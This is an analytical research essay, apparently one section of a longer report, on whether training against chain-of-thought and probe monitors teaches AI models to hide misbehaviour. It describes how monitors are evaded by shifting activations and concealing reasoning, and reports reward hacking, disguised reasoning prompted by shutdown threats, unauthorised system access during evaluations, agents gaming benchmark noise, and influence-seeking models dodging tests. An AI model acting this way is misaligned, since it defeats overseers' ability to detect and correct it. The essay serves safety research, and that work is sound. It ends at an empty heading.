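Yan and Hewitt trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the instructions, for example by favouring answers that exceeded a word limit in the prompt. The training used neither a monitor nor a penalty on suspicious outputs. After training, the models violated the intent of the task in 87% of attempts on average, and a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations. In the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times as much. Nothing in the reward favoured concealment, so low recall after training does not by itself show that a model has adapted to its monitor.

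### Reasoning shown to graders by accident

Developers have also accidentally given graders access to models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes such an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited group of customers. In about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a task), the code that computed the reward had access to the model's reasoning. The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

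*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists two earlier cases ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). A separate error exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders also had access to Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid giving them access. Comments on the LessWrong version of the post report that two later models were also affected, Opus 4.7 in 7.8% of episodes and Opus 4.8 in far fewer.

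This error could have let the reasoning change the reward in at most 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes. Code that checks only whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand. One commenter argued that all the affected tasks were graded this way, so no training against the reasoning took place. Another replied that a model may have done the grading and could easily have marked down a stated intention to cheat. The reply has some support, because Anthropic mentions that in some cases the reasoning was shown to preference models, which score responses by how good they seem.

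Redwood Research suggests altering only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and checking whether the reward changes. This would measure the pressure itself, while the 8% figure measures only how often that pressure was possible. Inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed the larger error, since the chance of missing something present in 8% of inputs is 0.92 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would almost certainly have missed the smaller error.

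Anthropic does not know how much the exposure changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers some effect plausible. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for previous models. The higher rate is weak evidence that the exposure did harm, because Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6 and the same error had affected both.

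Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 make a slightly better comparison, because Opus 4.8 had much less exposure. According to a commenter who cites Anthropic's documentation, the reduction had no significant effect on SHADE-Arena results or other tests of monitorability. Opus 4.8 did have less control over its reasoning than other recent Anthropic models, as one would expect if exposure increases that control. But the two models presumably differed in other ways.

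### Redwood's estimate for OpenAI's models

OpenAI found similar mistakes when it built a system to detect training on reasoning and ran it on past training runs. It shared a draft of its investigation with Redwood Research, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

Redwood Research considers a hypothetical case in which the model mentions a misaligned, power-seeking goal in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader lowers the reward in those attempts only. The share of all attempts in which the reasoning changes the reward is then

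1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000. The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. (The printed figure would be right if the grader's access to reasoning changed 1% of its scores, a possibility that the review also discusses.)

Such a small share could still matter if the run was large enough. Redwood Research guesses that the run may have involved ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If each attempt used 10,000 tokens, the run would have included a billion attempts, and 15,000 of them would have carried the penalty. Yan and Hewitt's models learned to ignore a word limit in about that many attempts.

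Redwood Research thinks it plausible that the run, even scaled down to 1.5 parts in 10,000, involved more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how quickly training damages monitorability. The corrected figure makes this less likely. Under the assumptions above, the printed share would mean 150,000 penalised attempts, more than the roughly 100,000 in one of Wong and colleagues' runs. The corrected share would mean about a seventh of such a run. The possibility is still worth taking seriously, particularly because a more capable model might learn faster.

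### Whether small pressures add up

These comparisons assume that a weak pressure over a long run has the same effect as a strong pressure over a short one. In Redwood Research's version of the assumption, if the standard deviation of the reasoning's effect on reward is 1/10,000 of the standard deviation of the total reward, training on N attempts should change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 attempts in which the reasoning accounts for all the variation in reward.

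For a plain gradient method with very small steps, linear scaling follows from simple addition, because a push one ten-thousandth as strong, repeated ten thousand times as often, produces the same total. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against linear scaling in practice, but it presents no test and suspects that AI companies know more.

Linear scaling could overestimate or underestimate the effect of a weak push. Random drift in the parameters also accumulates, roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so in the example above the long run would have the same total push as the short one but 100 times as much drift. Other parts of training may also keep restoring the original style of reasoning, in which case a weak push would level off at a small displacement. On the other hand, the Adam optimiser divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients,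 so a weak but consistent push on a parameter that little else affects could have more influence than linear scaling predicts.

The standard-deviation rule also needs care when the penalty is rare. Suppose a penalty as large as the usual spread in rewards falls on 1.5 attempts in 100,000. Its standard deviation is about 0.4% of the total standard deviation in reward, because standard deviation shrinks only with the square root of the share of attempts affected. The pressure therefore looks about 260 times as strong as it does when measured by that share. The two measures differ because, for the same rare mentions to account for all the variation in reward in the imagined short run, each would have to reduce the reward by about 260 times as much. Experiments on monitorability usually penalise common behaviours by ordinary amounts, so it is better to compare them with OpenAI's run by the number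 of attempts affected.

### No measured loss, and what the tests could miss

OpenAI concluded from several pieces of evidence that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Giving the grader access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores. Scores on a general test of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected, though it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning, and the pressure did not change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model.

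This is good evidence against a large, general loss of monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis and says the investigation removes about 80% of the concern that the exposure had added about deploying the models.

The tests could still have missed a narrow loss. The grader with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as those graders agreed with one another when their prompts differed slightly. If the prompt differences changed 3% of scores, for example, the comparison could not rule out a 1% effect from the reasoning. The general monitorability score might not change if a model stopped mentioning a goal it had previously mentioned in one attempt in a thousand. OpenAI's experiments covered properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and pressure could change rare admissions at a different rate from those properties.

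Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3% chance that the exposure suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning matters. The one-parameter calculation also suggests that a penalty on such rare mentions would act slowly, unless its effect generalised from other behaviour. A small probability therefore seems reasonable, although judging this from the public evidence requires much trust in OpenAI. Redwood Research says the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected the company of reporting selectively.

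Even in Redwood Research's hypothetical case, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action the model was attempting. The main loss would be evidence about the model's goals before it acted on them. To narrow the uncertainty, Redwood asks for the average difference between scores given with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training. OpenAI could calculate this from its graders without retraining a model.

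## How monitors are revised and how much they recover

Premise 4 is that developers seldom revise monitors and that the revisions do not fully restore the monitors' lost performance. In the toy model of revision intervals, a full refit every 1,000 steps was enough to keep the trained model from gaining a lasting lead, so how much each revision recovers matters as much as how often revisions happen. Real revisions vary widely in how much they recover, and developers often respond to a failure by changing something other than the monitor.

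### Patches and rollbacks

In the OpenAI run where two cheats spread to nearly every task, the monitor flagged the cheating. The team noticed each cheat and fixed by hand the bugs that made it possible, and the rate of cheating then fell steeply, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). These fixes changed the tasks, not the monitor.

A successful patch also removes the pressure to hide that cheat, because selection on concealment is P·q and q falls to zero once the cheat stops working. But the patch does nothing about cheats the team has not noticed. OpenAI doubts that manual checking will scale, because a person cannot realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

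Developers can also undo what the model has learned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before these habits appeared and changed the training environments so that the model would not learn them again.

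Developers can roll a model back to an earlier checkpoint, an option with no equivalent in the evolution of foxes and rabbits. A rollback removes the model's whole lead over the monitor at once, even if nobody knows how to improve the monitor. It also discards all the training done since the checkpoint, so the loss is small only when someone notices the problem early.

### How often laboratories revise

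Anthropic has been building tools to catch bad behavior during reinforcement learning since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it detected only late in training. The tools began as a few classifiers and grew into an automated check on all training environments, before and during a run. The company says it has tried to keep them up to date with each new generation of models. If that meant one revision per model, the time between revisions would be about as long as a training run, but the statement is too vague to confirm this.

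Some revisions follow incidents instead. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. By the end of August it had deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, adapted a version for training, and planned an update for environments the first version did not suit. In these accounts, neither company says how many training steps or weeks passed between revisions, so there is little direct evidence that revisions are infrequent.

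Anthropic describes a shortage of human attention in more detail. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and problems accumulated faster than people could fix them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A more accurate monitor would not by itself have cleared the backlog or stopped reviewers from dismissing correct flags.

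### Moving the threshold

The smallest revision to a probe changes only its threshold, the score above which it raises a flag. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how much changing the threshold can repair. Shire and Kim set the threshold of each harmful-prompt probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with an updated version. In the first phase of the study, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

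The probes could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, so the update shifted the scores but barely changed their order. In the first phase, resetting the threshold using harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, with no new labels.

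AUROC is a poor guide for developers who need to know whether a threshold needs attention. Across the many layers that Shire and Kim tested in the first phase, a rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the probes whose false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, while estimating the false-alarm rate directly from stored harmless prompts flagged 92%.

Moving a monitor's threshold cannot repair every kind of failure. For example, suppose harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and 75% recall. If training lowers all scores by 2, recall drops to 9% and false alarms almost disappear. Moving the threshold down to 0.33 restores the original recall and false alarm rate. But if training lowers only the harmful scores by 2, recall drops to 9% while false alarms stay at 1%. Because the scores of harmless prompts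 haven't changed, resetting the threshold on them leaves it at 2.33, and recall stays at 9%.

Something like the first case occurred in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen. The researchers trained models to lower the score of a frozen harmfulness probe. The activations for harmful and harmless answers stayed separable, but both moved together until the harmful ones crossed to the safe side of the probe's fixed boundary. The models kept complying with harmful requests. This evasion worked completely against the old probe but would have been easy to reverse.

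### Refitting the probe

A fuller revision fits a new probe to the changed model's activations. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, after training Gemma-3-1B against toxicity probes. Gemma-3-1B is a small model, and it had no previous alignment training. A separate text classifier supplied the labels. In the DPO runs, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments and was then trained to prefer the reply with the lowest probe score to the one with the highest. In the supervised runs, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a penalty discouraged activations that the probe scored as toxic.

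The old and new probes had the following AUROC after training:

| Training method | Probes used in training | Probes retrained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one probe | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, one probe | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 0.958 | 0.957 |

The retrained probes were accurate in all four runs, and Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining makes large collections of probes mostly unnecessary. However, the old probes had lost very little accuracy, so there was little to recover. Retraining clearly helped only in the supervised run with one probe, and in the DPO run with one probe the new probes did worse than the old one. The lowest figure, 0.770, came from probes retrained after a DPO run that used the text classifier, without a probe, to choose the preferred replies. With only one run of each kind, that could be noise.

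The pressure to evade was also weak. Like the DPO models that Cundy and Gleave trained with a lie detector, these models learned from a fixed set of replies and could not try out new ones during training. The supervised penalty acted directly on the model's activations, but toxicity only fell from 38% of replies without the penalty to 35% with it. These results show that toxicity can remain easy to detect after weak pressure, but they do not show how much a refitted monitor would recover after strong pressure.

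*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a longer decline in probes tracked while GRPO trained a model on a coding reward. These probes read information about the model's context, not deception. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 lost, or about half. The information behind the remaining loss may have disappeared from the activations or taken a form the probe could not read, and the study does not distinguish between the two.

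### Replacing the monitor with a stronger model

A language-model judge is easier to replace than a probe. OpenAI's monitor was GPT-4o with a simple prompt, so OpenAI could upgrade it by giving the same prompt to a newer model. How much recall this recovers depends on why the monitor was failing. Anwar and colleagues point out that the reasoning may lack the relevant information, may contain it in a form that is hard to follow, or may state it clearly while the monitor still gets the answer wrong. A stronger monitor can correct wrong answers and might decipher some obscure reasoning, but it cannot use information that the reasoning leaves out.

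In OpenAI's penalised run, for example, a better monitor reading the same innocent-looking reasoning would probably have caught few additional cheats, but GPT-4o would have caught many if it had been shown the altered tests.

Anwar and colleagues' safety experiments allow a rough comparison between replacing the monitor and changing the model it monitors. Monitors read the first part of a small model's reasoning about a harmful request and predicted whether its answer would be safe. The researchers also trained the small model to write more informative reasoning. The figures below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe ones. Guessing gives 50%.

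| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano, original model | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, original model | GPT-4.1-nano, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 63.8% | 70.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% | 64.5% | 66.1% |

Switching the monitor from GPT-4.1-nano to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, probably the stronger monitor, gained three to four percentage points. Training the watched model while leaving the monitor unchanged gained three to ten. The comparison is imperfect because the training also changed how often the watched model gave unsafe answers.

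### Making the model easier to read

These gains came from training with the same reward for informative reasoning that partly reversed concealment in Anwar and colleagues' coding experiment. The researchers cap the reward so that the most informative quarter of attempts earn nothing extra, to stop the model from collecting reward mainly on prompts where its reasoning is already informative. The method uses no labels or monitor verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

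Anwar and colleagues got their largest recovery on a customer-support task designed by Haskins and colleagues. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, and warned of shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment. The model learned to disguise its reasoning, although none of the documents contained an example of this and no reward favoured it.

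The researchers then trained this model for 700 steps with the reward for informative reasoning and tested it on 200 new scenarios. When a product had a defect, the model's behaviour changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that denied the defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Refusals to answer | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Answers that disclosed the defect | 17.3% | 74.6% |
| Monitor's recall on denials | 39.5% | 93.1% |

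Because the two improvements multiply, the share of answers in which the model denied the defect without being caught fell from about 34% (55.6% × 60.5%) before the training to about 1.7% (24.5% × 6.9%) after it. The reasoning did not get longer on average, and rewarding length alone left recall at 38.8%.

In this experiment, 700 gradient updates to the model made an unchanged monitor far more effective. Developers choose what each update rewards, so they can train a model to be easier to monitor, whereas foxes cannot breed rabbits to be easier to see.

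This experiment reversed concealment that the model had learned from documents, whereas premise 3 is about concealment learned from a penalty. The coding experiment tested concealment learned from a penalty, and recall rose only from 1.4% to 37.4%. Cheating also fell, from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%, so undetected cheats dropped from about 85% of attempts to 17%. Most of this drop came from the model switching to correct solutions it could already write. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the gap in recall may be due to something other than how each model learned to conceal. Anwar and colleagues also leave open how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion.

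### The examples a failing monitor misses

A model can be rewarded for informative reasoning without any examples of evasion, but a monitor usually needs examples to learn to recognise a new form of misbehaviour. A failing monitor is a poor source of them. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 10,000 attempts and the monitor catches ten. Reviewing its flags produces only ten examples, all of which it already recognises. The other 90 are spread among about 9,990 unflagged attempts, so someone checking these at random would find one in every 111 on average and would need about 11,000 checks to collect 100. If the model cheated a tenth as often, collecting 100 would take about 110,000 checks.

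This assumes that the person checking can recognise a cheat. Hidden tests make that possible for many programming tasks, but deception is harder to label. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and that the workarounds proposed so far are valuable but not enough on their own. Anthropic's reviewers made mistakes even about training environments that an automated monitor had already flagged.

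Stored examples can help when the misbehaviour is familiar and only the model's activations have changed. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers refitted their harmfulness probes on the same 1,500 labelled answers every time, running those answers through the current model to get fresh activations. This would not work for a new kind of lie missing from the stored answers. It also does not work for every change in activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, found that monitors refitted without examples of the evasion still missed most evasions.

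The shortage of examples limits how much developers gain by revising a monitor more often. If they halve the revision interval but find missed cases no faster, each revision can draw on only half as many new examples. The total number of examples stays the same, although developers can use each one sooner.

### Retraining a probe inside the training loop

Developers who have labelled examples could retrain a probe every few steps while training the model against it. In the toy model, shorter retraining intervals always helped the monitor. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, suspects that in practice frequent retraining could do more damage than leaving the probe frozen. Nanda reasons in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that gradient descent usually takes the easiest way to lower its loss. Against a frozen probe, that may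 mean moving the activations past one fixed boundary, and developers can probably then train a new probe that works. If they retrain the probe every 100 steps, each evasion of this kind soon stops working. The evasion that lasts is to represent the behaviour in a way that probes in general cannot easily read, which might also break other interpretability tools.

Nanda also expects regular retraining to make the probe more effective as a training signal, so retraining may improve behaviour now but make detection harder later. The post presents all this as intuition that needs testing.

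One commenter distinguished three possible outcomes of training against a probe. The model may behave better without shifting its representations, it may shift them but leave them readable by a refreshed probe, or it may shift them so that no refreshed probe can read them. The commenter argued that a successful refresh gives no reason to expect the next one to fail. If the representation has stayed readable as it moved, it will probably continue to do so, and the odds are no worse than when training began. Nanda answered that repeated refreshing puts much more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable" and will eventually destroy it.

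Both could be right about the odds. If each refresh had an independent 1% chance of pushing the representation permanently out of reach, the next refresh would always look safe, but the chance of losing the probe within 50 refreshes would be about 40%. They disagree about how large that risk is and whether it grows, and they could not settle either question in the exchange.

Commenters also disagreed about whether it matters how the probe's score enters training. Nanda worried more about letting gradients pass through the probe than about adding the score to a reward, because gradients specify exactly how to change the model's activations. One commenter expected the reverse, because gradients through a single probe would mostly disable that probe, while reinforcement learning might produce changes that defeat many probes. Another noted that a conventional reward model is close to being a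 probe on a model's last layer, and that its use does not seem to have ruined interpretability. Nanda thought that retraining probes in the middle of a large training run would be very inconvenient, but a commenter estimated that it would take a few days of work, which would make long intervals between revisions largely a matter of choice.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested the question directly by passing gradients through the probes. The researchers trained two models that complied with harmful requests, and a third, Qwen3-14B, to be more honest. For harmfulness, they compared a frozen probe with one that kept learning after every model update and one refitted from scratch each time. They penalized drift from the original model throughout.

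With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero while the models remained harmful. Updating the probes substantially reduced harmful compliance, though often because the models produced garbled text or misread the request, for example by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb" dish. Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe, and its answers stayed coherent.

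New probes fitted after training worked almost as well as probes on the original models. For harmfulness, their best AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 across the methods, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For honesty, it was 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.99. These results count against the view that retraining a probe during training quickly destroys the ability to probe the model, and they support Nanda's expectation that a new probe would work after training against a frozen one.

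Nanda's concern about retraining still applies, though less strongly. Each figure comes from the best layer, and some later layers became harder to monitor, but only when the researchers refitted the probe from scratch after every update. The runs were also short, with 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. Retraining every 100 steps, as in Nanda's example, would take 5,000 steps to reach 50 refits, so the model would have a hundred times as many updates in which it could develop a representation that probes cannot read.

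## Keeping the monitor out of training

Developers can protect a monitor whose verdicts feed into the reward by retraining it every few steps. They can also keep the monitor out of training and use it only to judge the trained model. Training then does not reward the model for evading this held-out monitor, however many gradient steps it takes and however rarely anyone revises the monitor. In the formula for selection on concealment, P·q, the penalty P is zero. Premise 4 counts slow revision as a weakness, but it does little harm here because the model never encounters the monitor during training.

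### Rejecting models instead of correcting them

Matt MacDermott made the case for held-out monitors in March 2025 with an example that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises. Developers have a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as they intend. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If they trained 1,000 models from randomly chosen ideas, the results would on average be:

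| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned. So if developers discard every model that fails and try another idea until one passes, they have a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned model.

Now suppose the training objective also penalizes failing the test. MacDermott assumes the test is easy to circumvent, so a small change in parameters would let a failing misaligned model pass. Training finds that change, nearly every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. Unlike the 50%, which follows from Bayes' rule, this figure is a judgement about what training would do.

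Only 18% of models pass, so developers need about 5.6 training runs on average to get one, and there is a 14% chance that ten runs produce none. That would be expensive with full-sized models. But the number of rejections also limits how much the test can select for evasion. Keeping 18% of candidates applies log₂(1/0.18), or about 2.5, bits of selection, where one bit means halving the field. For any trait,

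share among passing models ≤ share among all models / 0.18

so the test can make a trait at most 5.6 times as common. Misaligned models that can pass the test reach this limit exactly, going from 9% of all models to 50% of those that pass. The filter teaches no model to hide anything, but it does keep the ones that the test already misses.

A monitor used in the reward can apply far more selection. Wong and colleagues' runs included about 100,000 attempts, and a yes-or-no verdict on each could supply up to 100,000 bits. Many verdicts would be redundant, so the total would be much lower, but it could still be far more than 2.5 bits.

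### When filtering achieves little

The filter helps much less when the test is weaker and fewer ideas are sound. If only 1% of ideas are sound and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a model is aligned rise from 1:99 to 2:99, so a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Passing seven independent tests of this quality would raise the odds that a model is aligned to 128:99, or 56%. But if 80% of aligned models and 40% of misaligned ones passed each test, only about one model in 270 would pass all seven. Few developers could afford that many training runs.

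MacDermott's 50% also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently, but ideas from one research community may share the same mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is back to 10%, because the failure is as strong evidence against all the ideas as the pass is for them. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. Developers who always continue until a model passes end up with an aligned one 10% of the time, just as they would without the test. To benefit from the test, they have to treat early failures as a reason to stop and look for different ideas.

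Training against a test can also turn out better than in MacDermott's example. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training against the test usually makes the ratio of pass rates less favourable, but it may improve the odds before the test if some models learn to be honest instead of evasive. The table below adds invented cases to MacDermott's two. It assumes that aligned models pass a held-out test 90% of the time and that every model passes a test used in its training.

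| Approach | Aligned before the final test | Misaligned models that pass it | Aligned among passing models | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with test A | 10% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train against A, mostly teaching evasion | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Train against A, often teaching honesty | 60% | 100% | 60% | 1 |
| Train against A, often teaching honesty, then filter with B | 60% | 10% | 93% | 1.7 |
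| The same, but B shares many of A's blind spots | 60% | 60% | 69% | 1.3 |

Training against test A beats filtering with it only if training leaves more than half of models aligned. Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments suggest this can happen when the detector is strong and the starting model is mostly honest, though it may be rare otherwise. A second test, held out of training, improves the result even when training against test A has worked well, but the improvement depends on how much the two tests' mistakes overlap.

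### Selection by developers

MacDermott assumes that developers choose ideas at random, but real developers learn from earlier results. If models trained with one method keep failing the held-out test, developers will drop that method and try variations on whatever scored better. They also keep the models that pass and build later versions from them, so the test affects which models survive even though its results are never used in a reward.

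*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, another online post, treats training and deployment decisions as parts of one process. A motivation gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes that motivation to be selected, whether by a gradient step or by a developer's decision to deploy the model. The post says held-out checks put misaligned motivations in a "double bind", because the behaviour that earns the most reward in training may lead developers to reject the model.

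However, these checks can also favour motivations that are harder to find. In the post's example experiment, developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward accepts and reveals itself, while one that seeks lasting influence refuses because accepting would prompt developers to change it. Discarding every model that accepts therefore removes the reward-seekers but keeps the influence-seekers. This applies only to models capable of that kind of planning, and the argument includes no estimate of how many there are.

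Developers select among models far less often than training takes gradient steps, but each time they reuse a test, a misaligned model gets another chance to pass it. Suppose developers make 20 variants of a misaligned model, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real variants would resemble one another, so the chance would be lower.

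Beren Millidge, quoted in the LessWrong post, compares this to the statistical problem of multiple comparisons and suggests similar remedies. Developers could test a model more strictly the more rounds of fine-tuning it has had. They could also reserve some tools they never train against, and abort the whole process if any of them raises an alarm. The simplest statistical remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tries. Keeping the overall risk at 10% over 20 variants would mean that each misaligned variant could have at most a 0.5% chance of passing, and few tests for deception are likely to be that reliable.

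Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, automated this kind of search. Five AI agents worked in parallel on one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and saw the scores on three to five benchmarks before proposing another. The agents never saw a further, held-out benchmark. For all ten faults, the method with the best score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. Heavy selection on test scores produced improvements that generalised here, although optimising a single benchmark did not.

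Because the researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they reclassified it as a validation set (data that guides choices between candidates). They kept a separate test called Petri, which simulates adversarial conversations with the model. They had not used Petri to select anything, and the chosen methods still did better on it than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. A held-out test loses its status as soon as someone acts on the result, so developers need another in reserve.

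Chen and colleagues also warn that each winning score is the best of roughly 150, so it is biased upwards. Picking one method out of 150 applies about 7.2 bits of selection. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the winner would score about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Some agents exploited this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The researchers detected and excluded cheating of various kinds in 2.4% of 1,601 agent trajectories.

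Developers may also repair a failing model instead of discarding it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which can make models behave badly in unrelated conversations. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The repaired models could pass standard evaluations but still sometimes gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding data. A repair may therefore hide a fault from evaluations without fully removing it. MacDermott's calculation would not apply to these models, because it assumes that developers replace a failing model with a new one drawn from the same list of ideas.

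### A simulation of deceptive beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models what happens when developers repeatedly use test scores to choose which models become parents of the next generation. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which measures how well it scores on the test, and a true value, which measures how much good or harm it does. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative.

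In the simplest version, both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

which is 25% when signal and value are unrelated, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1. Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness F is the average signal of the activated beliefs. A model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), so a larger β means stronger selection on test scores. Offspring are exact copies of their parents, unless the simulation includes mutation, which replaces some beliefs with others from the full pool.

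Across 50 runs with the correlation ρ at zero, the average share of deceptive beliefs ended at 35%, compared with the 25% expected at the start. Selection favoured beliefs with positive signals, and at zero correlation, half of those were harmful. With ρ at 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. Changing the selection strength β mainly affected how quickly the population settled, and the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21%. Without mutation, stronger selection could only filter the existing beliefs faster.

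Eicher next drew beliefs from three clusters, which were beneficial, neutral or deceptive on average. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population. Some of this increase may come from the definition of a deceptive belief. The neutral cluster's average value was only slightly above zero, so some of its beliefs probably counted as deceptive from the start.

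Mutation gave selection more variation to act on. Under the strongest selection, it raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but average true value did not improve. As β rose from 1 to 15 in the runs with mutation, true value fell from −0.058 to −0.083, a decline that developers would have missed if they looked only at test scores.

The last set of simulations let the test change over time, so it is the most relevant to revising monitors. When the evaluator added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, test scores did not change significantly and average true value fell by 0.060. When the evaluator became better at telling good beliefs from bad ones, the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value by 0.122, without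 a significant change in test scores.

The results are consistent with the claim that frequent revisions help little if they do not improve the monitor. But Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether the successful combination needed all three. The simulated models also do not learn or try to mislead anyone, and each belief's signal and value are mostly fixed. The simulation makes it plausible that developers could preserve harmful traits by selecting on test scores, but it provides little evidence of how quickly this would happen at a real company.

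### Whether to hold every monitor out

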